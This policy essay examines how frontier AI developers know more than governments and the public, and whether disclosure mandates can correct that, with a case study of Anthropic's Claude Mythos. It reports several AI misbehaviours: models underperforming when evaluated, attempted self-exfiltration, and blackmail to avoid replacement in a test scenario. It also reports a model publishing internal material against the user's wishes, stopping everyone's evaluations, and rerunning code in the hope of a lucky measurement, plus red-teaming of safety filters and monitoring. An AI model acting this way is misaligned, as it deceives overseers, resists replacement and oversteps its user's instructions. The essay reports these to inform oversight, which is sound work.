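# Information Asymmetry in Frontier AI Development and Whether Government Transparency Mandates Can Correct It

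## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. The seller of a used car, for example, knows how often it has broken down, while the buyer has to guess. In artificial intelligence, the few companies that build the most capable systems know more about them than almost anyone else, including the governments that have to decide whether to restrict those systems, prepare for them or leave them alone. Some governments have responded with transparency mandates, which are legal duties to disclose information to the public or to officials.

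Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Few companies can afford to train such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A university that doubts a company's account of its model therefore cannot build its own to check. The US government also lacks the inside knowledge it had of some earlier technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the government helped to fund and develop those technologies, while private firms hold critical facts about frontier AI.

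### What the companies know first

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the first thing a developer knows that outsiders do not. The company sets it when planning a training run, before the model exists. Laws often use training compute as a threshold, so whether a law applies to a developer can depend on a number that only the developer has.

For a time after a model is finished, nobody outside the company has seen it. The developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and sees every result. Outsiders later see the results the company puts in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on reports they had submitted themselves. Their average transparency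 scores were 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects once in use.

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from selling a product. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model read its private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Outsiders can learn about a released product from users' complaints and researchers' tests, but they have no such evidence about an internal model. The most important internal use here is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Outsiders who cannot see that work misjudge both the current model and how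 soon the next one will arrive.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that only the developer can answer. They include what share of its internal computing goes to internal models, whether those models run for minutes or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

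Developers also know about incidents and plans that outsiders cannot easily see. If a model tries and fails to copy itself out of the company's systems, there may be no evidence of the attempt outside the company. There is even less outside evidence of plans for the next training run or for how the company would respond to a bad test result. AI researchers used to routinely publish much more of their work, and outsiders now learn some important things late, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the extreme case, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

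Developers themselves do not know some of what outsiders want to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release. In some experiments, models have performed worse when being evaluated than in other settings. A mandate that makes companies disclose their test results cannot make the tests any better.

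### Hidden facts and hidden actions

AI developers know more than outsiders about how capable and safe their models are and how carefully they test them. Economists call the problem of hidden facts, such as a model's safety, adverse selection, and the problem of hidden actions, such as careless testing, moral hazard. The two problems have different remedies.

A hidden fact already exists when someone asks about it, so the remedy is to disclose it in a form the recipient can check, either as a test result with enough detail to repeat the test or through access to the model itself. The recipient can learn a lot from one thorough check, but the findings may no longer hold once the model changes, and internal models change often. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, with each change too small to count as a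 new model.

Asking a company about a hidden action is less useful, because a careless company can describe its diligence in the same words as a careful one. The textbook remedy is to reward or punish results. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers an employer who cannot see how hard an agent works and so ties pay to profit. Pay that rises with profit makes sense when high profit is good evidence of effort. A company's record of severe AI accidents is poor evidence of its care. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company has a 1% chance of disaster in a given year and a careless one 2%. The careful company then has a 99% chance of a clean year and the careless one 98%, so a regulator learns almost nothing from a clean year, and the evidence from a disaster comes too late to prevent it. The remaining option is to monitor the conduct itself through records, inspectors and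 employees who are free to talk.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

There is a respectable argument that none of this requires government. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a sealed box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and the buyers know that the seller knows. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Economists call this process unravelling, and Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold information but may not lie.

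In this example, three AI developers have models whose safety is worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer. The buyer cannot see safety directly and values any developer that does not disclose at the average of all those that do not. The last three columns of the table show what each developer ends up with after paying for any disclosure.

| Developer | True worth | All stay silent | Disclosure is free | Disclosure costs 20 |
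|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 90 (speaks) | 70 (speaks) |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 (speaks) | 45 (silent) |
| C | 30 | 60 | 30 (exposed) | 45 (silent) |

If no developer discloses, each gets 60. A can do better by proving its 90, so it discloses. That lowers the average of the remaining two to 45, so B gains by proving its 60. Only C stays silent, and the buyer can infer from this that C's value is 30, so all three values become known without a law requiring disclosure.

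If disclosure costs 20, A still discloses, because it nets 70 by doing so and would get 60 by staying silent. B would net only 40 by disclosing and gets 45 by staying silent, so only A discloses, and C sells for 15 more than it is worth. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) report the general result that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. They observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones remain silent.

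For an AI company, the main drawback of disclosure is the risk of revealing sensitive information, rather than the paperwork. Charnock and colleagues note that details about internal models could alert rivals to a new training run well before release, and that a precise account of safeguards could help people get around them.

### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling needs claims that somebody can check. If developers can say "90" without penalty and nobody can test it, all three say "90" and the buyer goes back to paying 60 for each. Grossman excludes such claims from the argument, giving the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" is a similar claim. Even checkable claims may not be enough. Milgrom concedes that the unravelling model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and shows that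 when buyers can absorb only a few pieces of evidence, the seller picks the most favourable ones. A system card could likewise contain only true statements and still leave out less favourable evidence. A fully rational reader would allow for this, but the evidence that Dranove and Jin review gives little reason to expect that readers will.

Outside evaluators could partly close this information gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. But evaluators have a conflict of interest when the firms they evaluate choose and pay them. Dranove and Jin discuss bond-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate, and smog inspectors, who may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency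 attracts customers.

A developer may also be silent because it never ran the test. Suppose the example includes a fourth developer that has never tested its model and that the buyer would value at 60 on general grounds. If disclosure is again free, A and B still disclose their results, but C can now stay silent. The buyer cannot tell C from the untested developer, so it pays 45 for either.

Forcing firms to publish what they find can make this worse. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show that firms investigate risks more when they may keep bad results to themselves, so requiring disclosure can mean they find less to report. In an earlier version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) found that this difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Strict liability is hard to rely on for AI, because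 victims may struggle to trace a harm to one developer's choices and the largest harms could exceed what any company can pay. A duty to disclose test results therefore looks much stronger when developers must also run the tests.

The most serious failure, to my mind's eye of any regulator, concerns people who never buy anything.

Unravelling depends on buyers' willingness to pay for safety. A firm shopping for a coding assistant will pay to keep its own data secure, but it has little reason to pay for lower odds that a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. If the 90, 60 and 30 consist entirely of protection for third parties, all three models sell at the same price and no developer gains by spending anything on disclosure. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, audits, procurement rules and investors' due diligence could restore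 some of the missing price difference, though it does not claim that markets alone can protect society. Such remedies are hardest to apply to internal deployment, where there is no sale and so no buyer to be suspicious of a developer's silence.

Dranove and Jin report a finding by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that mandatory disclosure is wasteful when sellers stay silent only because disclosing is expensive. In the three-developer example, a law that made B and C disclose would cost 40 so that one could sell for 15 more and the other for 15 less. This objection to mandates is sound if the only aim is to help customers pay the right price. It is weaker if the information would change what someone does. For instance, a government might ask for a delay, or a bank might repair its software before a model with new hacking capabilities came out.

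### Five ways to move the information

Publication is the simplest instrument. Companies publish system cards and frontier AI frameworks (written policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their models). Anyone can read these documents, including experts officials would not have thought to consult, and they create a record. Charnock and colleagues think this record leaves developers with only a weak incentive to mislead, since regulators can later hold them to what they wrote. But rivals and attackers read the documents too, which limits how much detail companies can include.

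Confidential reports, which only officials see, harm developers less than public ones and so can include more detail. But customers can't pay developers more because of a report they never see, so a law usually has to give developers a reason to report. Confidential reports are also still hard to check. Kwon and Casper complain that a regulator who receives summaries without the underlying evaluation data has to trust the company's description.

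Incident reports can reveal dangerous capabilities and careless practices to officials, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong and do not describe the ordinary operations that led up to it.

Powers to demand documents or inspect premises reveal the most, and they are best suited to uncovering hidden actions. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, where they have live access to monitoring data. In AI, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's agreement, and found several new vulnerabilities. An honest written description of the same systems could have missed them. But to use these powers, an official has to know whom to ask and for what. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a company's models to establish that the law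 covers it, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until they have established this. Compulsory registration helps identify the companies, but not their models.

Whistleblower protection shields employees who report what they have seen, so it can expose actions that the company would leave out of every document. It works only if an employee recognises the problem and accepts the risk to their career, and if the law covers that kind of problem. CSET cites an open letter in which current and former AI company employees objected that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, when many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated.

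### Who receives it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sets a useful standard for disclosure: the information should be available, shareable, legible and verifiable. Whether it meets each of these criteria depends on who receives it.

The public, including customers, journalists, independent researchers and voters, can compare a company's statements over time and press for action, but rarely has access to unreleased models. Officials such as ministers, legislators and emergency planners may have the authority to act on a warning but no way to judge whether a test result justifies one. Government technical staff can make that judgment. They work mainly in government AI institutes that study and test frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave these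 two institutes non-public versions of their safety filters, the testers found ways around them, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards.

Technical staff may have no authority to issue orders, so their findings have to reach someone who does. CSET suggests that a body such as CAISI could receive a report that a model's hacking ability had risen sharply and pass it to the Department of Homeland Security, which could prepare defences. It also warns that too much government secrecy would create mistrust abroad, and says that publishing even fairly sensitive findings would let people outside government respond too.

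## How AI research moved from open publication to secrecy

In June 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost every large language model since. The paper gave the size of each layer, the training settings and the datasets, and it linked to the code. It also reported that training the larger version took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. A university lab could repeat the work and a rival could build on it. A year later OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, used the transformer in the first of its GPT models.

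Publishing in this much detail was normal in AI, even inside large companies. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how US technology firms hired university researchers in the mid-2010s and let them keep publishing. The promise of publication helped recruit them, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Publishing did little harm to the companies' business at the time. Google made its money from advertising, so a competitor that copied the transformer took few customers from it.

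### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would encourage their researchers to publish papers and code. But in the organisation's 2018 charter, they wrote that they expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

The first real case was GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its design and results but released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, saying that people might use them to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It then released larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong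 evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy in August. Some researchers thought the restriction was hype, but it did fit OpenAI's stated worry, since a spammer would need a working model and not just an explanation of its design.

OpenAI's 75-page GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the training settings for eight versions, the training compute for each and the share of the data that came from each source. OpenAI did not release the model, and soon began selling access to it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, reused the published settings for its own 20-billion-parameter model because it lacked the resources to search for better ones. The paper identified two of the data sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", an omission that mattered later.

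The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 consists mostly of test results and a system card. The only details OpenAI gave about how it built the model were that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained to predict text using public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. One graph plots performance against training compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see how well OpenAI predicted the result from smaller models but not how much computing any of the models used.

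OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change.

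### Google's publication rules

Google moved away from open publication at about the same time. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to a May 2023 *Washington Post* article by Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck.

Albergotti found that by early 2024 leading AI firms were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. Google had said little about how Gemini, its main family of models, worked. The chief executive of another large AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when Albergotti asked whether the company would publish its discoveries.

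Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris gave the most specific account of Google's publication rules in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. They reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the laboratory had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. One researcher said they could not imagine it releasing the transformer papers now.

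These are journalists' accounts, partly from anonymous staff, and Google has not published the rules. The accounts fit what people elsewhere in the industry say openly. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT showed that companies could make a lot of money by selling models. Socher thinks a startup should publish only once it is profitable.

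### Fewer papers, with less in them

Counts of papers show a milder change than the anecdotes do. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of industry-funded papers has fallen by 14% since 2020. These shares could have fallen without companies publishing fewer papers, because universities may have published more.

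The averages also combine older technology firms with leading AI startups, which a July 2026 study found publish far fewer papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft had the most publications and citations of any companies between 2010 and 2023. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, which counts papers through 2025, still ranks Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft first, with several Chinese companies catching up quickly. Google is near the top of both counts even though it is one of the companies that tightened its publication rules.

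A count of papers doesn't measure how much each one discloses. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), told Albergotti that large companies still published many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models and that the most capable ones are the least transparent. Companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

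*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones. This seems to be evidence against a move toward secrecy, but the study suggests that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If companies hold back their commercially important work, the average documentation of their published papers will look better even if no team has become more open.

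Companies also seem to lose little standing by publishing less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that other researchers have engaged more with industry-funded work since 2020, even as its share fell, and that large companies now depend less on top conferences for citations.

Outsiders lose something when laboratories stop publishing. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, told Hemmadi in 2024 that companies' closed models were far ahead of open ones at handling images and sound along with text, but that the gap was smaller for text alone. The industry had started on text models while laboratories were still publishing, and models that handle several kinds of data arrived after many had stopped. Open developers had also had less time to catch up on the newer models, so I would not put too much weight on this, but the pattern is what one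 would expect if publication helps others follow.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, is the best-known attempt to measure openness directly. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include frontier models as well as many weaker ones. A developer scores one point for each of 100 indicators it meets. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, how the model works and how people use it. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

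| Edition | Developers scored | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | 40 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports scores from 12 to 54 in the index's first edition, for which the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they asked developers to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. All eight developers in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Much of the rise came from information that companies disclosed because the researchers had asked for it.

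*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then recorded a fall to 40. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and what happens once people use their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team added new indicators, tightened several old ones and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The new entrants cannot account for that drop, but the stricter indicators could account for some of it. Several large developers probably became less open, though the index cannot measure precisely by how much.

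When companies submit their own information, they earn points for disclosing figures, such as training compute, that the researchers usually have no way to check. They can also write their reports to suit the scoring. Because every indicator counts equally, a company could collect points for its usage policies and documentation while withholding the few numbers that a government most wants. IBM earned an admirable 95, but it does not build frontier models, so officials cannot learn about the most capable systems from its disclosures. A score for a released flagship model also reveals little about models that the company uses only internally.

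*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly found "systemic opacity in key areas" in June 2025, including data acquisition, safety practices and testing before release. The two findings are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the report's two lead writers.

### Do the motives fit what companies withhold?

Competition best explains this secrecy. OpenAI left the model size, training method and hardware out of the GPT-4 report, and those are the details a rival would want, as EleutherAI's use of the GPT-3 paper shows. Smaller companies also hold back information. ServiceNow, which sells business software, told Hemmadi that it is less likely to publish about technology it is building into products, and that when it does publish, it replaces its private datasets with public ones. Companies raise the same concern about competition when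 they invoke trade secrets against disclosure laws.

Concern about misuse explains the GPT-2 decision much better than the GPT-4 one. Someone who wanted GPT-4 to write phishing emails could buy a subscription, and would gain nothing from knowing how many chips had trained it. Competition provides a more serious safety argument for secrecy. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI worried that developers racing to keep up with each other might lower their safety standards. If publishing a method lets more companies build a dangerous model, keeping it from competitors is also a safety measure. An outsider cannot tell a company with this motive from one that only wants to protect its profits, because both would withhold the same things.

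Fear of theft is a good reason to guard a model's weights (its trained parameters) and the details of the company's security, but a weak reason to hide the number of parameters, which a thief would learn from the weights anyway. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers. This makes a model's written reasoning worth hiding. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

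Legal exposure may help explain why training data is now among the subjects on which AI developers disclose least. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Their complaint used the GPT-3 paper as evidence, arguing that a collection as large as Books2, one of the training datasets listed in the paper, could have come only from pirate libraries. OpenAI did not mention lawsuits among its reasons for withholding GPT-4's details, so this motive is an inference, but the complaint gave company lawyers a reason to advise saying less about data.

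Reputation is harder to prove as a motive, because few companies would admit to it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes one way it could work. By being vague about which version of a model it submitted for testing, a developer could give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one, and look good to both. The paper argues that developers have an incentive to do this, but does not report that any have.

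Disclosure can also bring a company bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude Opus 4, facing replacement in a fictional scenario, tried to blackmail an engineer. Many headlines described this as a problem specific to Claude. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail.

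### Safety research that stays inside

Companies have a reason to publish safety research even when they keep other work secret, since everyone gains when a rival's model is safer. Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it was committed to publishing all its safety research and held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to release it.

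Companies probably leave much of their research unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many results are too small to justify it. Some safety findings, such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, would be dangerous to publish before the company has fixed the problem.

Safety research and capabilities research also overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer, partly to make AI systems do what people want. The same technique made chatbots good enough to sell. A company that promises to publish safety research but not capabilities research has to decide how to classify such a method, and has a commercial reason to classify it as capabilities research.

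Safety knowledge can be a competitive asset. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of self-driving car companies and found that firms withhold crash data partly because what they learn from it gives them an edge. An AI company whose agents reliably stay within their instructions has a similar edge with business customers.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a mathematical model to give another reason why laboratories stay silent. In the model, a laboratory that finds evidence that a capability is dangerous can publish a warning so that defenders can prepare. But the laboratory must have observed the capability to find that evidence, so the warning also hints at its progress, and a rival may respond by making its next research investment sooner. Advanced laboratories lose the most when this happens, so they withhold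 warnings more often than less advanced ones.

Paying laboratories to report has a limited benefit in Ding's model because, although more of them issue warnings, rivals also react to each warning more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advanced laboratory values issuing a warning at 2 but loses 10 if its rival speeds up in response. It will warn only if it thinks the chance of that reaction is below 20%. A payment of 1 raises the limit to 30%. What a warning implies about the sender's progress stays the same, so someone who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the race had sped up. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the reaction to each warning. These results are theoretical and have not been tested with data on real laboratories. They matter only where rivals learn something from a warning that they had not already guessed.

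### What developers still publish

Frontier developers still publish long system cards, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 ran to more than 100 pages, much longer than the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic has also published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and in November 2026 OpenAI released years of data on how well its base models predict text. But while the GPT-3 paper explained how to build a model, a system card describes how a finished one behaves. This makes it more useful to someone worried about the model's risks and much less useful to someone trying to reproduce the model.

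Some Chinese developers still explain how they build models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model and a paper describing its training method, including approaches that had failed. It disclosed much less about its training data. Meta also shows that releasing weights does not make a company open. Albergotti called it the "lone outlier" in 2024 for publishing its research and partly opening its Llama models, but its transparency score had fallen to 31 by the end of 2025. Weights let outsiders run and test a model, but they do not reveal what data went into it or how the company uses its successors.

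Open weights are also risky because users can strip out the safety features and nobody can recall the copies. Hemmadi notes that researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, want a ban on releasing the weights of the most powerful models.

Computer security experts have argued for decades about whether secrecy makes systems safer, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies their experience to AI. Flaws exist whether or not outsiders are allowed to look for them, and systems tend to become more robust when independent researchers can examine them and report what they find. Yet the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage such work, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. I find the argument for outside scrutiny persuasive for flaws that a company can repair, but less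 so for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon, because no software update can withdraw those.

Competition, misuse and theft are reasons to keep information from rivals and criminals, but not from a government office that can keep it secret. But a company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment has as much reason to be vague with officials as with the public, because officials may act on what they learn.

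## Claude Mythos and other things outsiders learned late

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its staff had already been using versions of the model for six weeks.

### From first use to public announcement

Staff got access to Mythos on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Early in training, Mythos had looked likely to be so capable that the company, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. A team ran about a dozen quick checks, including one that replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing unwanted goals and recommended going ahead.

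Some other companies also had the model before the public knew of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme that uses Mythos to find and fix security flaws, said that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. According to Tech Brew, a confidentiality policy at first limited what partners could share, but Anthropic later let them pass their findings to other security teams, regulators and the public.

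It is harder to establish when officials heard about the model. The April announcement mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials about its offensive and defensive abilities, but gives no date. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior officials before launching Glasswing, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The system card also lists government organisations among the outside groups that tested the model. Officials may have had a month's warning or a day's, and an agency can do much more in a month.

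| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic opens an early version to staff | Employees |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Security partners begin using the model | Those partners |
| Before April 7 (date unclear) | Anthropic briefs senior US officials | Some federal agencies |
| April 7 | Anthropic publishes its announcement and system card | Everyone |

Anthropic appears to have briefed officials voluntarily, even though it was in a legal dispute with the government. The government had tried to declare the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge had blocked the move while the case continued. Another company in that position might not have briefed officials at all.

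After April 7 the public knew about Mythos but still could not try it. On May 28 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and in its system card Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not surpass Mythos Preview. Anyone who judged the company by its newest public model was therefore judging it by something no better than what employees had been using for three months. The gap in hacking ability lasted longer because Anthropic designed it to. Claude Fable 5, a later model, has filters that pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that it performs much like Opus 4.8 on those tasks. Decisions such as the later export controls on Mythos and Fable depend on what the best model can do, which testing the public model would not have shown.

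### What Anthropic learned in those six weeks

In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering and wrote working attacks for many. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside testers found that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No earlier frontier model had completed it. Mythos failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

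Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because publishing them would have helped attackers. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document and does not reveal its contents. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. It is less clear that the same reason justified withholding the model's existence. Had a hospital's security team known about the model, it could have used March to speed up its repairs, even without details of any specific flaw.

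Anthropic staff used Mythos extensively in their daily work and tried to find out how much of that work it could automate. Some of the tasks appear in the system card's examples of failures. One employee asked for a tutorial on adapting code for a different kind of chip. Another asked the model to make some code run faster, and it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's remark that the model was "widely used internally" as an example of developers' brief public statements about internal use. The remark doesn't specify which parts of the training pipeline Mythos was used in, which is the sort of detail that proposals for reporting on internal deployment are meant to obtain.

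Employees also gave Mythos more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model put internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's evaluations. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic admitted that when it began using these early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed.

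A report to government on February 24 would have contained none of this, because Anthropic did not know it yet. Officials who heard about the model only at the start would have learned the reassuring result of the review but not about the incidents that followed.

Anthropic held Mythos back, though it noted that its published safety policy did not require it to. Even a careful reader of the policy could not have predicted the decision.

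### The fourfold productivity figure

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos than without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Extreme answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of 2, 4 and 32 is the cube root of their product, or about 6, while their ordinary average is about 13.

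These are employees' estimates of their own speed, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question alongside the figure. Because the comparison is with no AI at all, some of the gain comes from tools that staff had before Mythos. A separate survey asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

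Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is unclear what Anthropic meant by the 4x figure. Read literally, the figure would mean that Mythos was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. It says that if this were true, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

Anthropic drew a milder conclusion, estimating that its overall progress had less than doubled in speed. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by much less than four times. The company estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders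 cannot check the estimates behind this calculation.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with a more important question, whether AI was already speeding up AI development. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, and it found that this measure had risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading to Mythos as before, depending on where it placed the turning point. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. This was its most direct evidence that AI had not caused the change, but also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Outside reviewers saw more of the evidence, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

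### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about the pace of progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how prediction is measured. A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative logarithm. The average over many words is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction.

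OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A fall of 0.022 raises the probability that a model typically gives to the right next word by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

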